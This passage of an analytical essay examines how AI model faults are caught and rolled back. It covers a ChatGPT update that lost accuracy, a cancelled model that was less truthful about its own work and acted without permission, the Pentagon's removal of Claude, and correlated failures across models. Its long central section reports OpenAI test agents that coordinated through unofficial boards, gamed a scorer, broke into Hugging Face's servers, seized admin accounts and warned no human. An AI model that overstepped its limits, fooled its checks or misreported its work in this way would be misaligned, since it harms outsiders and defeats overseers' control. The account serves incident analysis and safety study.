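Most of these drops are small. The MentalHealthBench score fell 3.05 points, and the new version's standard error is about 0.97. If the old version's standard error was similar, the standard error of the difference is about 0.97 × √2 ≈ 1.4, so the drop is a little more than two standard errors and probably real. Answers also became about 12% shorter, but the main HealthBench score adjusts for length, so shorter answers alone may not explain the decline.

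There is less evidence that the update reduced flattery than that it reduced accuracy. Mixed, a website about AI, noted that OpenAI had published neither sample conversations nor comparative results on flattery. The update may well have made ChatGPT less ingratiating, but outsiders have only the company's claim to rely on. The mistake, if it was one, also differs from the one in April 2025, because this time OpenAI had measured the side effect and released the model anyway. People on the free plan got the less accurate version, while Plus and Pro subscribers would get it only after using up their allowance of the better model.

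Earlier model updates had similar side effects. In 2023 Zou and two colleagues compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, and VentureBeat reported that the model's success rate on one question about prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that they saw no evidence of a decline in ability. The model responded differently to certain prompts, and users needed slightly different wording to get the same results. Even without a loss of ability, such a change can cause problems for users whose prompts suddenly stop working.

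Other updates have done better, at least by OpenAI's own measurements. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, that cut poor responses to people in distress by 65–80%. But each update changes the whole model, so the developer has to check again for faults it thought it had fixed. In this respect a model is harder to repair than a torpedo, whose new firing pin didn't affect how deep it ran.

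### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, relayed in Pearl (2026), *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, the new model was less lazy than its predecessor but less truthful with users about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

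Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off. Developers want a model to keep working when it meets an obstacle, but a model that never gives up may also ignore limits it should respect. Like the April 2025 update, GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in one way and got worse in another, but this time OpenAI recognised the problem before release, so no ordinary user received the model.

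OpenAI had better tests by then. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an OpenAI safety report from early October, includes tests for obeying restrictions and for not deceiving users. The cancellation is also consistent with the company's promise to let bad behaviour block a release, although one cancelled model is too little evidence to judge how reliably it keeps that promise. The cancellation did not stop the rest of the series, and on 26 October OpenAI published a safety report for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

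If a company cancels a release, customers go without the improvements and some may switch to a rival, but nobody has to give up something they already use. Withdrawing a release in its first few days is almost as easy. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google withdrew an AI feature from Google Earth after a day and Meta dropped an Instagram photo tool after a week. The flattering GPT-4o was also only a few days old when OpenAI replaced it.

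### Users who want to keep the old model

Withdrawing a model is harder after people have used it for months. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026 and move people to GPT-6.2. The company says it generally retires models two generations back, which frees computing power for newer ones. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reported users' protests. One user called GPT-5.6 the only model usable for cybersecurity research, another considered it the last great writing model, and a third said they would cancel their subscription. OpenAI had faced a similar backlash when it retired GPT-4o.

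Social media comments come mainly from the people who care most, so they don't show how many users object. Some of the objections are still sensible. A person who has learned how a model responds, or built work around it, loses something when the model is retired, even if its replacement scores better on average. OpenAI is retiring GPT-5.6 to save computing power, and could delay doing so. If it discovered a serious fault in a model that millions of people relied on, it would have less freedom to delay, and the protests would probably be just as loud.

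Users can also push a developer back towards the fault it has been trying to remove. In August 2025, four months after the rollback, people complained that the new GPT-5 felt "colder" than its predecessor, and OpenAI made it "warmer", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks GPT-6 After Rocky GPT-5 Rollout*. A warm model can still disagree with users, but their ratings may not separate warmth from flattery, as OpenAI had found in April. In October 2026 Arizona's attorney general made the opposite complaint in a lawsuit, alleging that OpenAI had concealed features that made ChatGPT sycophantic in order to keep people using it.

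## Removing Claude from Pentagon systems in 2026

In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the military to adopt new AI models within a month of their public release. Seven weeks later he ordered it to stop using the model it relied on most, Claude, from the American company Anthropic. Removing Claude took the Pentagon more than seven months, whereas OpenAI had returned ChatGPT's users to an older model in about a day.

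The 30-day rule is in a strategy memo of 9 January from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In it, Hegseth directs his AI office to agree on a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release." He calls this "a primary procurement criterion," so a company that delivers new versions slowly may lose contracts. He argues that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." (Alignment here means that an AI system does what its developers and users intend.) Hegseth also told staff to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and he created a board that can waive any requirement not in statute. A presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated the 30-day rule, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an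 Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

Hegseth set no matching deadline for removing a model. He did tell programme managers to buy systems whose parts they could replace "at commercial velocity," which would make removal easier, but by then the military was already using Claude widely.

### From the order to the last day of use

The January memo also required new contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a supplier's AI. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that the law already forbade the surveillance and that its own policies restricted the weapons, according to CBS News' *Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations. On 27 February, after the talks failed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology,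 and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk." MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic's AI* reports that Hegseth allowed up to six months for the transition and that Anthropic had promised to help it go smoothly.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth orders the phase-out, with a deadline of 27 August |
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack Iran |
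| 6 March | A Pentagon memo gives units 180 days, until 2 September |
| 2 April | A second memo restarts the 180 days, which now end on 29 September |
| 1 May | The Pentagon expands its list of advanced AI suppliers for its most secret networks from one to eight |
| 27 August | The original deadline passes; a judge in California rules for Anthropic on the wider federal restrictions |
| 10 September | A senior official says that about 90% of the transition is complete |
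| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the Pentagon's ban by 2–1 |
| 5 October | The Pentagon says it has ceased using Anthropic's products |

Breaking Defense (2026), which obtained the April memo, reported the shifting deadlines, and MeriTalk reported the two court rulings. The March memo also allowed units to apply for exemptions beyond the deadline for critical operations where "no viable alternative exists," according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

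The war with Iran began the day after the order, and American forces reportedly used Claude from the start. Kane and Chaudhry write that the command running the campaign used it to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It did so through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the defence technology company Palantir that organises satellite images and other intelligence. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff were still using Claude for intelligence and for operations against Iran in the week before the Pentagon's statement, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The removal therefore took

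27 February to 5 October = 220 days ≈ 7.3 × 30 days

The last use may have been as much as a week earlier, which would make the total 213 days. Only the Pentagon has confirmed that use has ended.

It is also unclear which parts took longest. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago." The BBC's sources still described Claude as part of Maven. Michael should know, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to present the move as a success. Both accounts could be partly right if the main system had switched while some analysts kept using Claude alongside it.

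Comparing 220 days with 30 also means comparing a result with a target. In practice, the Pentagon has taken much longer than 30 days to adopt models. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) says that Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its cloud for top-secret work. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok arrived on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, on 31 August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* traces the ChatGPT launch to a 2025 agreement with OpenAI, so the launch came at least 243 days after the agreement. By that measure, the Pentagon took longer to bring in ChatGPT than to remove Claude. The 30-day target may be more realistic for a new version of a model whose supplier is already on the network.

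### Minutes to exchange, months to replace

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* gives a very different figure, reporting that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes. A source close to Palantir called it simple. That is plausible for the installation itself, because a program such as Maven sends text to a model and receives text back, and technicians can send the same text to a different model. The Patriot correction took ten days to reach Dhahran, but delivery was a small part of the problem with replacing Claude.

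But the Pentagon first needed a model it was allowed to install. In February, Claude was the only frontier model (one of the most capable) on its classified networks. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* explains that Claude had been the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest share of the Pentagon's cloud computing. Claude's rivals had closer ties to other cloud providers. In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

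A new system on a classified network also needs security certification. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The whole removal took about seven months. Either his estimate was too high for this case or the Pentagon shortened its usual process. Public information doesn't show which. Before the order, Defense One's sources had estimated between three months and twelve or more, a range that included the actual time.

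Replacing Claude itself took less time than replacing what people had built around it. A prompt is an instruction to a model, and people refine it by trial and error until a particular model gives useful answers. A workflow combines several such steps. Another model may respond differently to the same words, as GPT-4's users found in 2023 when only the version changed. Maven's developers had built many of its prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Operators also had to reconfigure the data they fed into the model, work out again how to share data with intelligence agencies that used Claude, and check that the replacement worked as expected.

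Suppose a headquarters has 300 workflows built on the old model, and each takes one person a day to rewrite and test. Technicians can install the new model in ten minutes, but a team of five would then need 60 working days, or 12 weeks, to convert the workflows. Ten times as many workflows would take more than two years, while ten times as many computers would add little time. The work grows with the number of workflows, whereas after the CrowdStrike outage it grew with the number of machines.

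People also have to relearn their habits. Each model makes characteristic mistakes, and experienced users of Claude knew which answers to double-check. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worried in Scientific American about people trusting the machine too much in the first weeks after a change, a tendency called automation bias. Users may watch for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's. Replacing a model can therefore cause errors even if the new one is just as accurate on average.

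Many users also didn't want to change. One contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff deliberately delayed the switch, and others prepared to return to Claude if the dispute ended. Some people went back to searching large data sets by hand in Excel. But in September, Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. These are all opinions, and I know of no published test that compares the models on the Pentagon's work.

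### If Claude had been faulty

The Pentagon removed Claude because of a dispute over contract terms, and nobody in the dispute had shown that the model was failing, so the 220 days are a repair time only by analogy. The deadline probably accounts for some of them. People who have 180 days for a job seldom finish it in 60, and in April the Pentagon restarted the 180-day period. The April memo also dropped the earlier description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk," which can't have made the removal more urgent. Managers also had a reason to wait because the case was in the courts. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, expecting a settlement before the deadline.

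A dangerous fault would have removed much of this reluctance. If it had appeared in one new version of Claude, the Pentagon could have gone back to the previous one, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, and most prompts would probably have kept working. Switching to another company's model is the slowest kind of withdrawal and would be necessary only if the fault affected every version or the supplier could not correct it.

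Administrators could also have cut off access to Claude, probably within hours, but its users would have had no substitute. According to an intelligence official cited in Steckler (2026), *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, older image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. If those figures are right, switching Claude off would have cut capacity by up to four-fifths in the middle of a war. The figures measure only speed, so some of the lost targets might have been mistakes. Still, a commander would want strong evidence of a fault before accepting such a loss, and collecting that evidence also takes time.

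Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. A second approved model would make an emergency shutdown far less disruptive, provided it did not share the first one's errors. Staff would also have to keep testing their workflows on both models, which costs money every month for a backup they may never need.

### Military AI as an "abnormal" technology

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology that will spread gradually, as electricity did, because institutions are cautious and new systems are hard to fit into existing work. They make an exception for military AI, and *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) builds on it. Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that the feedback that restrains civilian adoption is weak in the military and sometimes encourages adoption instead.

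A hospital that adopts a bad AI tool may face a lawsuit, and a company may lose customers. When a military system fails, the harm falls on taxpayers or on soldiers and civilians on the battlefield. Competition with an enemy also rewards early use, and in his memo Hegseth threatens to review the funding of exercises that leave out AI. Secrecy hides the results, because outsiders cannot check a classified list of targets the way a judge can catch a legal citation invented by a chatbot. Even the military often cannot find out what was at a place it attacked, and its officers have reasons to report success.

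If Sullivan is right, the main effect is on how long errors take to detect. OpenAI recognised the flattery in ChatGPT within about three days, when hundreds of millions of people were using it and many were posting its answers. A model that misreads one satellite image in fifty could go uncorrected for months if its few users never learn what the images showed.

Sullivan also describes military adoption as a "full sprint," but his case for this is weaker. Some of his evidence for the United States consists of orders and contracts, which do not guarantee use. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes eight kinds of barrier, including technical problems, old habits, training and the need for human approval. The Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. A programme called Replicator was supposed to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years but had delivered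 only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, a warship's captain put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

Steckler's main example is drones, and some of their problems, such as a shortage of motors and batteries, do not affect language models. He expects software to be simpler to build and cheaper to test. He also expects it to still depend on whether people trust it and can fit it into their work, and the months spent removing Claude support this. He thinks a major war would quickly remove political and bureaucratic obstacles, but training and integration would remain slow.

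The war in Ukraine has cut approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his side did not worry about failures: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." A unit can throw away a cheap drone and use another the same afternoon, but the Pentagon could not drop Claude as easily because so much other work depended on it.

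Sullivan and Steckler can both be right, because waiting eight months for a contract or a security clearance slows adoption without revealing whether a model gives wrong answers. Testing can reveal that, but the Pentagon has cut it. Steckler says a May 2025 memo reduced the central testing office's staff by nearly 74%, while Kane and Chaudhry say Hegseth cut it roughly in half. By either figure, the cut was large, and it came just before many more models arrived.

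### More models than testers

Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon cannot evaluate models as fast as it wants to adopt them. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but many of their examples can be checked. The testing office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The AI governance office began to build clearer test procedures in spring 2026 and then lost staff. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight committee, but the Pentagon had set up none of them by the deadlines. It also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

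The most recent public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures predate the war with Iran. The system may have improved a great deal since then, but Kane and Chaudhry complain that nobody outside the programme can tell whether it has.

Fast updates make the shortage worse. A security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. If a supplier releases a new version every three months, four to six versions will appear in that time, and the one that passes will be out of date. If the Pentagon instead installs every version within 30 days, users have to recheck their prompts and workflows each time or trust that nothing important has changed.

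Testing alone would not be enough. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew, even though the system had been tested far more thoroughly than it had been by 1991. The batteries were running in a largely automatic mode that their crews had learned to trust. Kane and Chaudhry use the case to argue for mapping a system's failures before fielding it. The case also shows that decades of testing can miss how people will behave around a machine, so Kane and Chaudhry want tests of whether operators still question a model's advice at wartime speed.

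They would speed up security authorisation, which establishes whether a program endangers the network it runs on, by granting it provisionally and then monitoring the program. A separate, independent evaluation would establish whether the model does what its supplier claims, and they would not relax it for anyone. Faster authorisation could also have shortened the removal of Claude, since its replacements would have reached the classified networks sooner.

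## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face together

The Pentagon took seven months to replace one model because so much work depended on it. Relying on one model also carries the risk that its copies may all do the same wrong thing. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

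Two reports on the attack came out on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who studied the agents' messages and written reasoning on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### A test that harmed outsiders

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can exploit known security flaws. About 1,200 of the agents found one another on an improvised message board. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. By 13 July the group had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of its source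 code, and posted some private data publicly. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but nobody can undo the copying of the code and data.

About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure its full abilities. The attack was therefore a failure of testing rather than of a product, though Hugging Face had no part in the test. In later experiments, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its normal product settings could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym.

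### How many copies took part

The share of agents that joined depends heavily on which agents one counts.

| Group of agents | Size | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | Tens of thousands | At most 3.5%, if there were at least 20,000 and only board users joined |
| All users of the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

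The 58% figure is based on a group that includes some agents that had probably finished before the attack began. The figure of over 90% better shows what agents did when they had the opportunity, although some of those agents may have helped only briefly.

Even then, the copies did not all behave alike. One agent described the attack as malicious in its reasoning and stayed out. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. The correlation between copies, ρ in the earlier formula, was therefore below 1. We cannot estimate ρ from one incident, because that would require many test runs and a record of how the number of failures varied between them.

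### Tendencies that every copy had

Copies of a model can fail together without any contact with each other, because training gives them all the same tendencies. If enough copies meet the same situation, many of them will do much the same thing.

OpenAI produced the best evidence for shared dispositions by accident, when it wiped a message board on 6 July that agents in earlier runs had built. The agents launched from 7 July could not read the old messages, but by the end of 8 July they had set up two new boards about five hours apart. The agent that started the more popular one did not know the other existed.

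OpenAI traced these habits to training. Some training tasks were impossible to complete as intended, and agents earned rewards for cheating or for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. The rate of serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the research model's training runs. The research model was also in training while the earlier board was in use, so it may have learned there that looking for other agents is useful.

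The situation mattered as well, much as cold weather did for the welded ships. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 tasks are 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. In proportion to their number, unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others:

(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents with more time were also more likely to end up on the board. Two copies with identical parameters could therefore behave quite differently if one had a solvable task and the other had several days to work on an impossible one.

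The copies were most alike in failing to warn a human about the cheating or the attack. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what each agent did and reasoned, and found three to six agents that considered giving a warning and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. If each agent had independently had even a 1% chance of trying, the chance that none of the 1,300 would try is about 2 in a million (0.99^1,300). A developer who hopes that one copy will report another should not assume that each copy decides independently.

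### What torpedoes cannot do

The agents could affect one another because they read one another's messages. Mark 14 torpedoes that ran too deep had the same fault from the start, and one torpedo's failure did not cause the next.

Early on 11 July one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and another confirmed it and reported it on the board. Before that, about 20% of the agents on the board had been involved in work against Hugging Face. The share then rose to over 90%, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the limits of its task, and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

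Communication can raise the number of failures as well as bunch them together. Suppose that 1,200 agents each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a way into some outside system. If they work alone, about one of them gets in on average. If they share a message board, the chance that at least one finds the way is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,200 ≈ 70%

and if 90% of the agents then use it, the average number that get in is

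0.7 × 0.9 × 1,200 ≈ 756

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how communicating copies differ from torpedoes. In the earlier formula, a higher ρ changes how failures cluster but not how many occur on average. A message board changes the average too, because all the copies can use a discovery that only one in a thousand would make.

Some agents had far more influence than others. During its active periods, one coordinating agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work from it, directly or through another agent. Recruiters pressed agents that were nearly out of time to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own chances of success, and several agreed for the good of the group.

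Agents also used the board to hold each other back. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the others on the board for consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. When an agent tried a risky experiment on its own computer environment and never reported back, others warned everyone within minutes not to repeat it. The copies were learning how to cheat, but they learned from a single failure much as engineers do.

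The agents also passed on a mistaken belief that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, which they had concluded from reading the research paper on ExploitGym. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce answers that the test would accept, but they did not submit them because they expected this check. Much of their later effort, including the attack itself, went into learning how to fool the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and passed.

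### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Shared dispositions and influence between copies both contributed, but neither report establishes how much each did. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts it gave the investigators by searching for agents that had used the board. The investigators therefore had no proper comparison group of agents that faced the same impossible tasks without hearing from other agents.

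The two causes are also linked, because an agent acts on a message only if it is inclined to, and the copies shared that inclination too. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes this carried over to unofficial channels. A model without that training might have ignored the same messages.

The agents' stated reasons don't settle the matter. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each.

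| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Taken at face value, the agents' stated reasons suggest that most joined for the sake of their own tasks. But the idea that Hugging Face might hold information about the scorer had spread through the board, so an agent could pick up its reason from another copy and describe it as its own. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions, while the investigators think the main motive was to understand the scorer.

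Researchers could separate the causes better by giving the same impossible tasks to copies that can communicate and copies that cannot, then comparing how many attack something outside the test. They could also plant messages on the board to see which ones the copies follow. The investigators could not run these experiments on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and told them that its own researchers had no access either.

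The investigation had other limits. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all of their data came from 7 July or later, so their work didn't cover the first warning signs. OpenAI initially gave them roughly 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited them back and provided a nearly complete set. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions.

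The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. These flaws are a bigger problem for the findings about motives than for the counts of messages and participants, which the investigators could check in other ways.

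### Ten weeks of warning signs

OpenAI had several chances to recognise the problem before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent with an impossible task tries to get around its restrictions |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message asking other agents for help |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and sees forbidden internet access |
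| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents are using a message board; the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents makes an internal service fail; staff find that someone has taken administrator control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
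| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reveals other unexpected activity by agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence of its own role and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

OpenAI detected the problem nine days after the attack began and 69 days after the first message between agents. The longer figure is the fairer measure of its detection time because the faulty habits were already visible in May. Hugging Face, which knew nothing about the test, noticed the intrusion and ended it within about two days.

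In June OpenAI's staff had already traced the suspicious activity to a particular test and seen that the agents in it were communicating. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand in early July what the communication meant. This was difficult partly because the behaviour was new. An agent that scans a network during a hacking test may look like an agent doing its job, just as an early torpedo explosion could look like a hit through a periscope.

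The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. Two days earlier, staff had discovered that somebody had seized control of an internal service. They closed the routes they knew about, and the agents found another within about a day. OpenAI doesn't attribute the quick restart to a rival or a deadline, so the restart isn't clear evidence of competitive haste. But OpenAI did put the agents back to work before anyone understood why they were behaving this way.

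Chance also affected how the episode ended. At around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut them down but do not know what it was. The attack had therefore lost much of its force by the time Hugging Face cut off access. OpenAI learned what had happened a week later, through an alert about a different set of intrusions inside its own systems. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out, although Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server.

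OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, in which AI systems read agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible for a repeat of the same attack, but it is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch new kinds of misbehaviour, because OpenAI improved its methods after learning what to look for.

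### How OpenAI stopped the agents

OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the 19 July alert and had blocked new ones by the next day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away its parameters. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down another saved version from the same family.

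By the definition used for the other cases, the repair time was therefore nine days, from 20 to 29 July. Most of the agents stopped much sooner, but OpenAI overlooked a version of a model on its own computers while it was searching for all of them. It is now building tools to halt every test of a given kind at once, which suggests it had no simple way to do so in July.

Material the agents had left behind remained after they were stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found some of it and used it to regain administrator control of an OpenAI service. During the cleanup, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. A navy doesn't have this problem when it withdraws a faulty torpedo, because the torpedo leaves no instructions that later torpedoes could use.

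OpenAI also paused training in August and again in September 2026, and it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These pauses and the July shutdowns are good evidence that a developer can halt its own systems, even when that delays its next models. Under OpenAI's new rules, its safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity that caused a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the staff on call on 27 June had followed such a rule, they would probably have stopped the test two weeks before the attack.

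Pausing research is easier than withdrawing a product, though. Nobody outside OpenAI depended on the research model, so pausing it couldn't set off the kind of user protests that followed the retirement of GPT-4o. The pauses are much weaker evidence of how quickly OpenAI would switch off a model that millions of people were using.

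## Whether AI models from different companies fail together

All the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran models from one company. Buyers usually protect themselves against a fault shared by every copy of a product by using several suppliers, as the Pentagon began to do for its most secret networks in 2026. A second supplier helps if the first withdraws its product or has a dispute with the customer. It protects against wrong answers only if the two companies' models make mistakes in different cases, and they fail together more often than one might hope.

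### Three models and one vote

Suppose a hospital puts every yes-or-no question to three models and takes the majority answer. Each model is wrong 10% of the time. The vote goes wrong when at least two models do, and if their mistakes are independent the chance of that is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Now suppose that 5% of the questions contain a trap that catches all three models, and that their other mistakes are independent. For each model to be wrong 10% of the time overall, it must be wrong on about 5.3% of the questions without a trap. The chance that the vote goes wrong is then

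0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058

| How the models err | One model | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| With a shared trap in 5% of questions | 10% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, the correlation between any two models is about 0.47. Voting still removes about two-fifths of the errors, but adding more models cannot bring the error rate below 5%.

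If a question has more than two possible answers, models that get it wrong may choose different wrong answers. A hospital comparing their answers then sees the disagreement and can ask a doctor. It gets no warning when the models choose the same wrong answer, so researchers often measure how frequently that happens.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

Engineers tried majority voting in ordinary software long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. The expected gain in reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

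In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and 27 did. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

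Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, they would have failed together on only about 126 if their failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared faults came from difficult parts of the problem. For example, the program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line. The angle they form is then either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is at the corner, and more than one student forgot the second case. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson identified all involved programs from both universities, so separating the programmers was not enough to prevent them. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, but not that it was useless. They also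 cautioned that they had tested only one fairly small program.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the first 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again in the geometry. Many programs used the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle enclosing them. Changing the company or the language did not reliably prevent this.

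Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still cut the average number of failures per million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program that caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program was about 173. The worst groups still failed 419 tests, probably because at least two of their three programs made the same mistake about circles.

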